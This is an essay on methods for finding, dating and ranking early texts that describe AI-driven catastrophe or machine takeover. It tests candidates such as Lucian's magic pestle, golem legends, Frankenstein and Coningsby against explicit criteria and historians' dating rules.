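# Early descriptions of AI-driven catastrophe: how to identify, date and compare them

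## What the chronology covers and the kinds of date it uses

An AI-driven catastrophe is harm to a whole society, or to humanity, that comes mainly from what artificial agents or automated systems do or stop doing. People described such events long before computers existed. The best-known descriptions include a newspaper letter by the English writer Samuel Butler (1863), the play *R.U.R.* by the Czech author Karel Čapek (1920), a 1951 talk by the mathematician Alan Turing, a paper from the mid-1960s by the statistician I. J. Good, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory (2003). The authors differ in stance, meaning whether they offer the catastrophe as a warning, joke, allegory, hope or thought experiment. Admirers of several of these texts call them the first such description.

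Butler's letter is the most popular candidate for the earliest description. It spread on social media in early 2025 after Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy drew attention to it, and news sites retold it as the story of a sheep farmer who foresaw AI doom. Jacobs wrote in *In 1863, one man warned us about AI*, an article on the technology site TechSpot, that the letter may contain the first published argument for halting technology to prevent machines from dominating people. *History of AI risk thought*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the broader claim that the letter contains the first recorded thoughts on machine intelligence as a risk to humanity. An older text that described the danger without proposing to stop building machines would disprove LessWrong's claim but not Jacobs's.

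Other writers start elsewhere. Infobae's *Cómo la ciencia ficción anticipó la inteligencia artificial* (2026) opens with Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Lessenberry's *More Than a Century Ago, He Saw AI* (2026) credits Čapek. In *Machina Ex Deux* (Playboy, 1961), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called machine takeover "hardly an original idea" and traced it back through *R.U.R.*, *Erewhon*, *Frankenstein* and the Faust legend to Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, which would make the worry at least three thousand years old.

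Infobae's choice looks like an oversight, since Butler had already argued much the same thing in the letter. The rest of the disagreement is about what to count. Clarke counted any creation of the human brain that might one day threaten its maker. At the other extreme, a reader commented under Jacobs's article that what Butler wrote had nothing to do with AI. Archival work can't settle the dispute between these two views.

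### Catastrophe and takeover

The definition of AI-driven catastrophe is deliberately wide. The harm must be on the scale of a society, so a golem that crushes its maker does not qualify, but there need not be a computer, a conscious machine, an intention to do harm or the death of everyone. The word "mainly" excludes wars in which people choose the targets and machines only fire the weapons. Stories such as E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a worldwide Machine keeps everyone alive underground until its repair system fails, qualify because of the words "cease to do".

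A machine takeover is an outcome in which machines hold the deciding power and people no longer do. Takeover and catastrophe often occur together, but a text can describe either one alone. Forster's Machine breaks down without seizing power. Butler imagined machines that rule people kindly, as people keep horses and dogs, which is a takeover whose harm is debatable. Treating the two terms as synonyms would misclassify both texts.

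### The existing chronologies

Several people have already put these texts in order, and each person's purpose explains most of what they included.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), posted on LessWrong, gives a timeline from 1863 to 1993. It includes items that introduced a significant new idea or argument about AI as a potential catastrophe. It excludes texts that only discuss whether AI is possible or when it will arrive, so it omits Turing's 1950 paper but includes his 1951 talk. When a commenter proposed adding the film *The Terminator* (1984), Muehlhauser declined because the film had introduced no important new idea.

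Another reader doubted that the exercise was worth the time. Muehlhauser answered that a history gives a truer picture of how many people developed these ideas, which reduces hero worship, and that it helps to predict how often people reach the same conclusions independently. The selection rule conflicts somewhat with that last aim, because a list that admits an idea only on its first appearance leaves out the repetitions needed to count independent discoveries, though the "see also" notes under many entries preserve some of them. The timeline has 13 dated headings for 130 years and none between 1863 and 1921. This gap means only that Muehlhauser found no new idea to record there, and doesn't show how much people were writing.

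Taylor and Dorin (2018) fill in much of this history in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*. They complained that people who debate AI and know some of its history rarely look back past the first digital computers. Their survey therefore runs from the 1860s to the 1950s, as they judged the history after that better known. A text qualifies if its machines can both reproduce and evolve. To reproduce, a machine or group of machines must make more of its own kind. Evolution also requires the offspring to vary, so that those better suited to their surroundings last longer and multiply.

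That rule does not require harm, so Taylor and Dorin include cheerful texts, such as the crystallographer J. D. Bernal's 1929 essay about space colonies that grow and multiply. Strictly applied, it would exclude a catastrophe without reproducing machines. They apply it somewhat loosely, because they include Forster's Machine, which only repairs itself and grows new parts. They also acknowledge that they searched mainly in English and may not know of relevant sources in other languages.

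In a footnote they add that the idea of machines that only reproduce is older than the idea of machines that also evolve. Their later book, *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), includes that older material and covers roughly 1650 to 1960. The same two people, working from the same research, therefore have two starting points about two centuries apart, solely because they changed whether machines had to evolve to be included.

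*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces the growth of AI existential safety as a research field. It defines the field's goal as keeping AI from endangering humanity in ways that would be morally at least as bad as extinction. It describes three eras: speculation until about 2000, formal work in the 2000s by Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a larger and more experimental field after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The paper states no selection rule, but in practice it chooses texts by their influence on later researchers. It begins with Turing and Good, and mentions Butler, Mary Shelley and Isaac Asimov in a single sentence as evidence that the fear is old. This selection is reasonable for the history of a discipline, but it cannot establish which description came first, because it leaves out early texts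 that nobody read.

*Timeline of AI safety*, a web chronology, has the widest scope and also records grants and the founding of organisations. It is meant to cover important fiction and speculation from before 2000 as fully as possible, and is more selective about later years. The first row is the golem of Chełm, an artificial servant of Jewish legend, listed under 1630–1650.

### Writing, delivery, publication and setting

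Suppose two people agree on what counts. They can still disagree about the order, because a text has more than one date.

The date of writing is when the author wrote the text, as shown by a manuscript, a letter or a later statement. The date of delivery is when the content first reached an audience in a talk, broadcast or performance. The date of publication is when the text was first printed or posted where the public could read it. Stories also have a setting date, the year in which the action takes place, which is not evidence of when the author wrote them.

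These dates can be more than a century apart. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, read a paper of his called "Ye Machine" to a debating society in Cambridge. It describes a mechanical brain of wheels and bands that could learn. Marshall speculated that such a machine might make others like itself, and that natural selection might act on the descendants. Taylor and Dorin report that the paper was not published until 1994. It was delivered about four years after Butler's letter and twelve years before George Eliot's essay on the same theme, but published later than every item in Muehlhauser's timeline.

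Short gaps between a work's dates also cause confusion. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Čapek's *R.U.R.* under 1920, when it was published as a book, while *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists it under 1921, when it was first staged. Muehlhauser also lists a lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann under 1948, when it was delivered, although it was printed in 1951. A single column of years can therefore mix two kinds of date without indicating which is which. Sources give three different years for Good's paper on the "ultraintelligent machine". Hackaday's *Musing On AI From 1964* (2026) dates it to 1964, Burden and colleagues cite it as 1965, and *Timeline of AI safety* gives 1965 for the writing and 1966 for formal publication. Only *Timeline of AI safety* links each year to an event.

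Setting dates can mislead in a more basic way. *When Victorian Locomotives Came to Life* (Taylor, 2026) describes two forgotten novels by a writer who published as W. Grove. *A Mexican Mystery* (1888) is set in the 1860s, and *The Wreck of a World* (1890) is set in 1948. A cataloguer who mistook these settings for publication dates could place the first novel beside Butler's letter and the second beside von Neumann's lecture.

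Which date to use depends on the question. A reader needs the date of writing to establish who thought of an idea first, and the date of delivery or publication to establish whether a later author could have picked it up. Delivery alone makes an idea available only to people who were in the room or heard from someone who was. A text has to be written before it can be delivered or published, so a known date for either is also the latest possible date for the writing. Delivery can come before or after publication, as Čapek's play and von Neumann's lecture show.

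### Date ranges and the ordering rule

The evidence often supports only a date range for a text, not a single year. The range runs from the earliest date the evidence allows, which historians call the *terminus post quem* (the point after which), to the latest, the *terminus ante quem* (the point before which). A text that reports an event cannot have been written before that event, and any text must have existed by the time somebody quoted, reviewed or bought it.

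The method works on any text, including recent articles about Butler. IFLScience, a popular science site, dated his letter to "nearly 162 years ago". The letter came out in June 1863, so the phrase must date from before June 2025. Mein-MMO's German article *Vor 163 Jahren sagte ein Schafzüchter die Gefahren durch KI voraus* has 163 years in its headline and 162 in its opening paragraph, which point to 2026 and 2025. Perhaps an editor updated one number and forgot the other. Internal evidence dates the sentence that contains it, but other sentences in a revised text may be older or newer.

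The chronology places text A before text B if and only if A's latest possible date falls before B's earliest possible date. Both dates must be of the same kind.

In an invented example, an undated pamphlet about rebellious looms mentions the opening of a railway in 1871, and an owner signed one copy in 1876, so its range is 1871–1876. A lecture on thinking engines survives in manuscript on paper watermarked 1874, and the lecturer died in 1879, so its range is 1874–1879. Neither range ends before the other begins, so the order is undecided. The pamphlet could date from 1872 and the lecture from 1878, or the lecture from 1874 and the pamphlet from 1876.

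The two ranges overlap, so their midpoints don't establish which work came first, although the pamphlet's is three years earlier. If every year within a range is equally likely and the two dates are independent, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. The pamphlet is earlier in 30 of them, the lecture is earlier in 3, and they share a year in the other 3, so the pamphlet comes first with a probability of about 83%. But the years may well not be equally likely. If owners usually sign books when they are new, the pamphlet belongs near 1876, and if it dates from exactly 1876, its chance of being earlier drops to one half. A newly discovered review of the pamphlet from 1873 would be much more useful than this calculation, because it would cut the range to 1871–1873, which would put the pamphlet before the lecture.

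If we set that review aside and add a third text, a story dated 1878–1882, the pamphlet comes before the story, because 1876 is before 1878. The lecture's date range overlaps with both, so the three texts have no single order, and we can establish only that the story was not first. A text is certainly first only if its latest possible date falls before the earliest possible date of every other text on the list.

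The list may also be missing texts. Taylor (2024), in *An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"*, added several works that had come to light since the book, including a 1916 novel by the Hungarian writer Frigyes Karinthy. The afterword describes it as the first significant work of the early twentieth century to cover machine self-reproduction explicitly, and the first since Eliot's in 1879, as far as Taylor and Dorin are aware. Later in 2024 Taylor came across a passing mention of Grove, whose 1890 novel has locomotives that build more of their own kind. Karinthy's novel is therefore not the first since 1879, though it could still be the first of the early twentieth century.

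### The order of work

The work has six steps, and each uses the results of the one before.

1. Decide what counts, and which kind of date will settle the order, before looking at the candidates. With a favourite already in mind it is easy to bend the definition until the favourite wins.
2. Find the texts, in more than one language if possible, and keep a note of where the search went. "First" means little without it.
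3. Date each text, with a separate range for each kind of date that it has.
4. Compare the texts, first by the ordering rule and then by content: what the machines do, how far the harm extends, and what stance the author takes.
5. Trace influence. An earlier date makes influence possible and no more than that; the evidence has to show that the later author read or heard the earlier work, or at least heard about it.
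6. Infer. Muehlhauser's question about how often people reach these ideas independently belongs here, since anyone who asks it before step 5 will count borrowings as discoveries.

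## Deciding which texts count, tested on candidates before 1863

The definition of AI-driven catastrophe breaks down into four yes-or-no tests, and a text counts only if it passes all of them:

- Maker: people made the agent, or something that people made did.
- Autonomy: the agent acts on its own or makes decisions, without a person steering every step.
- Scale: the harm reaches a whole society or the human species.
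- Cause: the harm comes mainly from what the agent does or stops doing.

The maker test excludes floods, demons and Martians, however much damage they do. It includes the children of an artificial creature and, in later texts, robots that build robots. It doesn't require a machine. Readers who feel that an AI-driven catastrophe must involve one can add that as a fifth test, though it would exclude more than they might expect, as *Frankenstein* will show.

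The autonomy criterion is easy to meet. It excludes a musket but includes a clay servant that finds its own way to the well when someone sends it for water.

Many of the later texts in the chronology are forecasts, so the scale test can't require that the harm has happened. A harm counts if the text states it, whether as an event, a prediction or a character's fear, but not if only a reader supplies it. A poem about a flooded house, for example, doesn't state a harm to industrial society, even if someone argues persuasively that industrial society is its real subject.

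The cause test depends mainly on who or what does the damage. An earlier human blunder matters little, since nearly every story of this kind begins with one, such as an apprentice learning only half a spell or a rabbi forgetting to switch off his servant.

A text can count whether its author was joking or serious, but we record the author's stance separately. Readers still disagree about how much of Butler's 1863 letter was a joke, so excluding jokes would make the order of the whole list depend on guesses about tone. Recording the stance keeps satire from being mistaken for sincere prediction.

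### Reading later ideas into old texts

A reader who knows how the history of AI turned out can make an old text pass almost any test. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, the historian Quentin Skinner (1969) attacked scholars of political thought for reading later ideas into old texts. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who contrasted the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of the people. Modern commentators argued over whether Marsilius therefore held the doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner thought the debate meaningless because the doctrine grew out of arguments about the fall of the Roman Republic that began some two centuries after Marsilius died, so he couldn't have meant to take part in them.

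One version of the mistake is to confuse a text's significance for later readers with what its author was doing at the time. Skinner called this the "mythology of prolepsis". He was equally critical of historians who collect "anticipations" and treat Locke as notable for anticipating Berkeley, or Glanvill for anticipating Hume, since Locke can hardly have intended to anticipate Berkeley.

Skinner's criticisms suggest three checks. The first is to describe what the author was doing in words the author would have recognised. "Disraeli marvelled at factories where machines make machines" passes this check, but "Disraeli foresaw the intelligence explosion" (a process in which each generation of machines designs a better one, faster and faster) does not. The second is to read the chapter around the quoted sentence, since the Marsilius debate started from little more than a chance likeness of wording.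 The third is to avoid describing an absence as a failure. As Skinner put it, "failing presupposes trying," so it is wrong to say that Mary Shelley failed to foresee software when she was not trying to.

Skinner also suspected that some classic philosophical texts contain quite a few jokes that contemporaries would have spotted at once, and suggested Plato and Hobbes as likely cases. Scholars could miss jokes in a colonial newspaper too, so it makes sense to write "unclear" in the stance column when there is little evidence.

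Skinner would not have approved of the chronology itself. He concluded that no one can write the history of an idea, only the history of the people who used it and of what they meant by it. But a chronology can establish when someone first described this kind of event from the contents of texts, without assuming that Shelley and Butler were taking part in one long conversation. Skinner's argument does apply if someone infers from the list that these authors all shared a worry about AI.

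Unlike Skinner, the sociologist Robert K. Merton offered a scale of resemblance. In a rediscovery, the later author arrives at an idea that an earlier one had already stated in substance, with its consequences. An anticipation overlaps with the later idea, but its author doesn't draw the same consequences. An adumbration is a faint foreshadowing whose author works out almost none of the consequences. Merton had little patience with people who hunt for adumbrations. He also had little interest in who came first, and cared more that people kept rediscovering the same thing (Merton 1963).

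The scale is based on how many parts of the later idea the early text states. For the intelligence explosion, the parts might be that artificial agents make more artificial agents, that the new ones are better than the old, that the cycle speeds up, and that people lose control of it. A text with all four parts already contains the idea, one with two or three anticipates it, and one with a single part adumbrates it. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but readers can check each part against the text.

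### The sorcerer's apprentice

The oldest candidate that comes close to passing is a comic story in *The Lover of Lies*, a dialogue by the second-century Greek satirist Lucian of Samosata. Several respectable men are swapping tales of the supernatural, and one of them, Eucrates, describes travelling with an Egyptian magician. The magician could dress up a broom or a pestle, say a spell over it and send it to do chores. Eucrates overheard the spell. While the magician was out, he ordered a pestle to fetch water, then found that he didn't know how to make it stop. He chopped it in two with an axe, but both halves went on fetching water. The magician came back, turned them into wood again and disappeared for good.

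Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797) keeps the water, the axe and the doubling, and makes the servant a broom.

In both Lucian's and Goethe's versions of the sorcerer's apprentice story, the servant works by itself and does the damage, so both pass the autonomy and cause tests. Both fail on scale, because the damage is limited to a flooded house. Lucian's version clearly passes the maker test, because the servant is a household object under a man's spell. Goethe's is harder to judge, because his apprentice complains about the spirits he called up, and if a spirit moves the broom, nobody made the agent. A strict judge would mark Goethe's poem "no" on this test and a lenient one "yes", but the poem fails on scale either way.

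The story does contain a wrongly specified goal, meaning an instruction that a machine follows as given, with results its makers did not want. Eucrates asked for water and did not say how much. Lucian drew no conclusion from this about tools in general, because he was making fun of people who believe in magic pestles. So the tale does no more than anticipate the later argument, in Merton's sense. The mathematician Norbert Wiener later used fables like this one to warn about automatic machines, but any danger to society in those warnings comes from his texts and is dated to them.

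Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, reports that Jewish writers in the 1840s first proposed that a golem story had inspired Goethe's poem, and sees the proposal as a sign of how highly they thought of him. The theory looks unnecessary, because Lucian's tale has the same plot, including the axe, while golem stories have neither the axe nor the doubling. Gelbin also points out that the poem was an obvious model for later golem stories, so some of the resemblance may come from their borrowing from Goethe.

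### Dating a golem

A legend has a vivid setting and usually no author, so it needs its own dating rule. Each version takes the date of its first written record, which proves that the version existed by then. People may have told the story earlier, but nobody can say how much earlier, or whether it ended the same way.

Whether a story counts depends a good deal on its ending. Artificial men appear in Jewish writing long before they cause any trouble. *Practical Kabbalah*, an introduction to Jewish magic, finds the earliest written example in the Babylonian Talmud, among stories from before about 500 CE. A sage named Rava creates a man who cannot speak, and another sage returns him to dust. The word "golem" comes from the Bible, where it suggests a shapeless mass or an embryo. According to Gelbin, mystics in the German-speaking lands first applied it in the Middle Ages to a silent man of clay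 brought to life by a Hebrew incantation. For them the ritual was a way to learn about divine creation, not to make a household servant.

The golem of Chełm, which *Timeline of AI safety* places in its first row, is a good test of the rule. Rabbi Eliyahu of Chełm, its supposed maker, died in 1583, so the story is set in the sixteenth century. The timeline's date of 1630–1650 fits a report by a Polish Kabbalist, who heard the story from several respectable people. In that report, the golem did hard work for a long time. Then the rabbi removed from its neck the word that kept it alive, for a reason the Kabbalist doesn't give, and it turned to dust. Nobody is harmed, so the report isn't evidence that anyone in 1650 feared artificial servants.

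The harm appears in 1674, when the scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil printed a letter from Christoph Arnold, a German Christian poet, in the notes to a huge work called *Sota*. *On the Golem of Chelm* (2011) summarises the letter. Arnold wrote that Polish Jews make a clay servant to do the housework and write *emet* ("truth") on its forehead. It keeps growing and getting stronger, and to stop it they rub out the first letter, which leaves *met* ("dead"). According to Arnold, a man named Elias Baal Schem let his golem grow until he could no longer reach its forehead. He told it to bend down and pull off his boots, then rubbed out the first letter, and the clay fell on him and crushed him.

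Arnold's version passes the maker and autonomy tests but fails the scale test because only one person dies. The golem doesn't rebel or disobey. It grows, then falls over when its master switches it off. It narrowly passes the cause test because the definition covers harm from what an agent stops doing. Gelbin notes that in Rabbi Jacob Emden's eighteenth-century retelling, the golem only slaps its maker.

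The tale's stance depends partly on who first wrote down the harm. Arnold was a Christian reporting what Jews supposedly did, at a time when hostile writers treated golems as Jewish sorcery. The Frankfurt orientalist Johann Jakob Schudt repeated the tale in 1714 as an example of "Kabbalist lies", and Jakob Grimm printed it in 1808 in a journal of the German Romantics. Gelbin argues that these tales' supposed origin in old Yiddish folklore is more than uncertain, and that they come at least partly from Christian German authors. The 1714 and 1808 printings also largely copy the one from 1674, so the three can't count as independent evidence of a Jewish tradition of warning about artificial servants.

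The most famous golem is the one supposedly made in Prague by Rabbi Judah Loew, also called the Maharal, who died in 1609. People who date the story by its setting put it in the 1580s, but the earliest known printed version dates from 1834, 225 years after Loew's death.

That figure was hard to establish. Leiman (2002), in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, dated the first printed account of the Prague golem to 1837. Leiman (2010), in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, moved it to 1836. The next year a blogger announced an 1834 source, a ballad in the periodical *Sulamith*, but had to withdraw it almost at once. *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011) explains that a scholar had written in to point out that the volume mentions events of 1838, 1840 and 1841. It came out in 1843, and someone had probably entered the wrong date in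 an online catalogue. The poet was also born in 1816, so he would have been eighteen in 1834.

The same post then cited a second 1834 source, which has held up. *Der jüdische Gil Blas* is a picaresque novel that Joseph Seligmann Kohn published anonymously. A long footnote about Prague's Old New Synagogue mentions Rabbi Loew's golem among the relics in the attic. A paper with God's name on it kept the golem alive, and the rabbi used one paper for weekdays and another for the Sabbath. One Friday evening he forgot to change the paper. As the congregation began the Sabbath psalm, the golem ran wild and the whole building swayed until the rabbi broke off the service and put in the right paper.

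Wilma Iggers, who edited Kohn's novel in 1993, dated it to 1834 in one book and to 1837 in another. The earlier date is right, because a German literary journal discussed the novel on 16 September 1834. Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, also name the novel as the origin of the Prague story. An annotated edition containing the footnote had been in print for nine years when Leiman gave the date as 1837, so one group of scholars can be unaware of a source that another group knows.

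Leiman thinks that people were probably telling the Prague story of Loew's golem by the second half of the eighteenth century, before it was first printed. But Leiman also collected texts from the period that leave it out. A biography of Loew from 1745 doesn't mention a golem. In 1784 Rabbi Saul Berlin told a miracle story about Loew but used a different rabbi for his example of a golem. The omission by Yedidiah Tiah Weil, a scholar born in Prague, is stronger evidence because he had a clear reason to mention the story. In a sermon of 1780 he set out to prove that golems had existed close to his own time, and he named two makers, neither of them Loew. The story may have been circulating in Prague by then, but Weil either hadn't heard it or didn't think it worth including.

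The folklorist Leopold Weisel retold the golem story for *Sippurim*, an anthology of Prague Jewish tales. Gelbin dates his version to 1846, while *How the Golem Came to Prague* (Dekel and Gurley, 2013) dates it to 1847. In a passage that Gelbin quotes, Weisel made Rabbi Loew a skilled mechanic and the golem his automaton. This is the only golem before 1863 that would meet a definition requiring a machine, and it leaves its maker unharmed.

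### A forged old date

In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, published a book about Rabbi Loew and the golem, which he said was an old manuscript by Loew's son-in-law. The foreword, excerpted in Posen Library's *The Golem*, describes the book as a treasure that has lain in a library for three hundred years. A chronicler who believed this would treat the book as an eyewitness account of an artificial agent at work in Prague from 1580 to 1590.

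Leiman shows that the book can't be an eyewitness account. The supposed eyewitness has Rudolph II receiving Loew as king and emperor in 1573, when Maximilian II still held both titles. A contemporary account puts their meeting in 1592. The book also has Loew win over a Cardinal Johann Sylvester of Prague in a debate, but no such cardinal seems to have existed there or anywhere else. Such mistakes help with dating because a man living in Prague at the time would not have made them. They rule out the claimed author, though they don't give the exact year of composition.

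A letter dated 1583, in which Loew supposedly describes making the golem, turned up in the twentieth century, and some rabbis cited it as proof. Leiman reports that its forger worked from Rosenberg's book, which was itself a forgery, so the letter and the book don't count as independent sources.

Rosenberg's golem is also a protector, defending the Jews of Prague against the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes. The folklorist Gantt Gurley explains in the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits* that the golem of the older stories was a warning about one man with too much power, and that it became a protector only in the early twentieth century. The harm in Rosenberg's book is on the right scale, because a whole community is in danger, but people cause it, so the book would fail the cause test even if it were genuine.

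### *Frankenstein*

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein, a student of natural science, builds a creature, brings it to life and abandons it in disgust. The creature teaches itself to speak and read. People drive it away wherever it goes, and it takes revenge by murdering several of those closest to Victor. Judged by the murders alone, the novel fails the scale test, as Arnold's letter does.

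One passage late in the book changes the result. The creature has asked for a female companion and promised that the two will live in the wilds of South America. Victor agrees, but partway through the work he begins to think about what might follow. She might not keep a bargain she never agreed to, or the two might hate each other. They might also have children, and then "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth" and endanger the existence of the human species. Victor then tears the unfinished body to pieces.

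Victor's fear passes all four tests. He would have made the first pair, and their children would descend from his creations. The children would act on their own and endanger humanity by their own conduct. The reading also survives Skinner's checks, because it needs no word that Shelley didn't have. It attributes to her only the idea that artificial creatures might multiply and threaten humanity. Her novel appeared 45 years before Butler's letter.

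This is a single paragraph in a long novel about other things, so the chronology should list it as a passage and not as the theme of the book. But it is central to the plot, because Victor breaks his promise for the reasons it gives, and the creature's worst revenge follows from the broken promise.

The more popular objection is that Shelley's creature isn't a machine. In the Taipei Times, the historian Stephen Mihm (2023) called it "a thing of flesh and blood, not steel and circuitry", and credited Butler with moving the fear from monsters to machines. But if the fifth test excludes Shelley for using flesh, it also excludes Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", since Taylor and Dorin describe its robots as built from biochemical components. Few people who want Shelley off the list want Čapek off it as well. Čapek's robots do come out of a factory, but using that difference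 to keep them makes mass production the criterion, which would exclude a single superintelligent computer.

*Frankenstein* explicitly describes a danger to the human species, but it only distantly anticipates the intelligence explosion. It meets two of the criteria for that idea, because Shelley's creatures would make more of their kind and people would lose control of them. However, Victor doesn't imagine that each generation would be better than the last, or that the process would speed up.

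Mihm also suggests that the novel owes something to golem stories circulating in Prague in the early nineteenth century. The dates make this doubtful, because Kohn's footnote, the earliest known printed version from Prague, appeared sixteen years after the novel. An oral tale could have travelled earlier, but someone would have to show how it reached Shelley. The Chełm story is a more likely source, since Grimm had printed it ten years before the novel. In Gelbin's account, the debate over who borrowed from whom continues, and one of Weisel's tales in the Prague anthology contains obvious references to *Frankenstein*, so at least some of the borrowing went from Shelley to Prague.

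### *Coningsby* and a remark from 1847

Benjamin Disraeli, later prime minister of Britain, published the political novel *Coningsby* in 1844. Its young aristocratic hero visits Manchester to see what industry has achieved. The narrator says that "the mystery of mysteries is to view machines making machines", and that the sight fills the mind with curious and even awful speculation.

Taylor and Dorin open their survey with these lines and take them as a sign of the "profound potential" of such machines. Their quotation has gaps, one of which can be filled from the longer extract on The Victorian Web. The narrator has just come from a weaving room, where more than a thousand girls in coral necklaces are at work, "some pretty, some pert", and has admired the dyeing and printing of the cloth. The machine-making is the climax of a guided tour. "Awful" in 1844 could still mean "awe-inspiring",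 and the tone of the chapter favours that sense.

Coningsby himself goes a little further. Machinery that runs without manual labour overwhelms him, and he dreams of "cities peopled with machines". In the next sentence he calls Manchester the most wonderful city of modern times, though out of context the dream sounds like a nightmare about machines replacing people.

Disraeli's passage clearly passes the maker test, and a generous reader would also pass it on autonomy because of the hero's remark about manual labour. It fails on scale and cause because it describes no harm. It only slightly resembles a description of a self-reproducing machine, since a machine that shapes parts for a loom is making a different kind of machine. The passage meets one of the four criteria for the intelligence explosion, which makes it an adumbration.

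The date of the chapter in Disraeli's *Coningsby* is more certain than its claim to count. The novel's title page has the year 1844, and The Victorian Web records that Disraeli visited Manchester in 1843. If the chapter draws on that visit, he wrote it in 1843 or 1844.

People also cite a remark about calculating machines that a Richard Thornton supposedly published in 1847. The table below omits it because a quotation copied from one secondary work to the next is poor evidence of the original wording and date, as the two dates given for Kohn's novel show. Anyone who wants to add it would need to check the 1847 printing, first for a stated harm and then for signs that Thornton was joking.

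### Dropping one test at a time

*Frankenstein* is the earliest of these candidates to pass all four tests. The scale test affects this result most. Without it, the earliest is Lucian's satire, which is about sixteen centuries older. Excluding jokes as well makes Arnold's letter of 1674 the earliest. In *Playboy*, Clarke traced machine takeover back to Greek myth, in effect dropping the scale test and loosening the autonomy test.

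Without the maker test, gods qualify, and the flood stories of the ancient Near East are the earliest candidates by far. Without the autonomy test, ordinary machinery qualifies. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, then come before Shelley, if one blames the machines rather than their owners for the workers' misery. The table includes the Luddites as an example of a type, since people must have complained about machines before then.

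Dropping the cause test should not change which text comes first. *Frankenstein* remains the earliest unless someone also believes Rosenberg's foreword and so misdates a 1909 book to the sixteenth century.

Adding the machine test has a bigger effect than removing the cause test. No candidate in the table from before 1863 passes all five tests. Weisel's automaton and Disraeli's factories, for example, are harmless. Butler's admirers can therefore still credit him, rather than Shelley, with the first description, as long as they specify "machine" and accept that this also excludes Čapek.

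| Text | First written record | Maker | Autonomy | Scale | Cause | Stance | When it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Eastern flood stories | more than 2,000 years ago | no | yes | yes | yes | warning | without the maker test |
| Lucian, the magic pestle | 2nd century | yes | yes | no | yes | joke | without the scale test |
| Talmud, Rava's man | by about 500 | yes | yes | no | no | unclear | never |
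| Golem of Chełm, Kabbalist's report | about 1630–1650 | yes | yes | no | no | unclear | never |
| Golem of Chełm, Arnold's letter | 1674 | yes | yes | no | yes | unclear | without the scale test, if jokes don't count |
| Goethe, "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" | 1797 | disputed | yes | no | yes | unclear | never |
| Luddite complaints | 1810s | yes | no | yes | disputed | warning | without the autonomy test |
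| Shelley, *Frankenstein* (one passage) | 1818 | yes | yes | yes | yes | warning | with all four tests, or without the cause test |
| Golem of Prague, Kohn's footnote | 1834 | yes | yes | no | yes | unclear | never |
| Disraeli, *Coningsby* | 1844 | yes | generously | no | no | hope | never |
| Golem of Prague, Weisel's automaton | 1846 or 1847 | yes | yes | no | no | hope | never |
| Golem of Prague, Rosenberg's book | 1909 (claims to be about 300 years older) | yes | yes | yes | no | hope | without the cause test, if one believes the forged date |

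## Finding early texts and estimating how many are missing

*Frankenstein* is the earliest known text to pass all four tests. An older one may exist in a library, in a digitised newspaper or in a language that few historians of AI read, and no search can rule that out. But searching in a sensible order finds the easy cases with little effort, and the overlap between different people's finds gives some idea of how many texts they have all missed.

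### Starting from what other people have read

For fiction, the best place to start is *Science-Fiction: The Early Years*, in which the bibliographer Everett F. Bleiler described more than 3,000 stories from antiquity to 1930. Its indexes sort the stories by motif, date and magazine, according to Mullen's (1991) review, *Science, Fictive Science, and Science Fiction*. To find machine revolts, a reader can go through the motif index (65 pages, according to the bookseller Osiander) and read Bleiler's summaries of the oldest entries before looking for the originals.

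Mullen had noticed only two omissions, neither important. One was a 1914 story in *Smart Set*, a magazine where hardly anyone would look for science fiction. Bleiler deliberately left out a much larger group, the stories that first appeared in specialist science-fiction magazines. A second volume, *The Gernsback Years* (1998), covers those magazines from 1926 to 1936 (SF Encyclopedia, *Bleiler, Everett F*). A researcher who used only the first volume would miss David H. Keller's story about a robot nursemaid, "The Psychophonic Nurse", because *Amazing Stories* printed it in 1928.

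Bleiler also identified reprints, which can make a story seem much more recent than it is. Mullen had wondered for years about "On the Martian Way", a story in *Amazing* that seemed too skilful for the magazine's badly paid new writers. Bleiler traced it to a 1907 issue of *Broadway Magazine*. Since *Amazing* began in 1926, dating the story by its appearance there would place it at least 19 years too late.

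The online *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* is quicker to use. Its theme entries name the important stories and usually give the magazine and month. The "Machines" entry, for instance, leads to Herman Melville's "The Bell-Tower" (August 1855), about a mechanical bell-ringer. The story is older than Butler's letter but fails the scale test, because the machine kills only its maker.

The volunteer-maintained Internet Speculative Fiction Database is far bigger, with more than two million story titles. SF Encyclopedia's *Bibliographies* recommends it for works published since about 1950 but finds it less complete and reliable for those from before the Second World War. The database records the copies its contributors have seen, so the earliest edition it lists may not be the first. This problem is worse on other websites. Author Wars' *Mutiny of the Machines* gives 2015 as the year of a story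 by the Russian poet Valery Bryusov, who died in 1924. An English anthology that includes the story came out in 2015.

These tools are mainly for fiction. Letters, sermons and lectures depend much more on following references and searching archives.

### Following references backwards

Each text found can also lead to earlier ones, because its author or the scholars who have written about it may mention them. E. M. Forster later acknowledged Butler's influence on "The Machine Stops", so a reader who started with that 1909 story could trace it back to *Erewhon* and then to the letter of 1863. Taylor came across Grove's novel about locomotives that breed through a passing mention.

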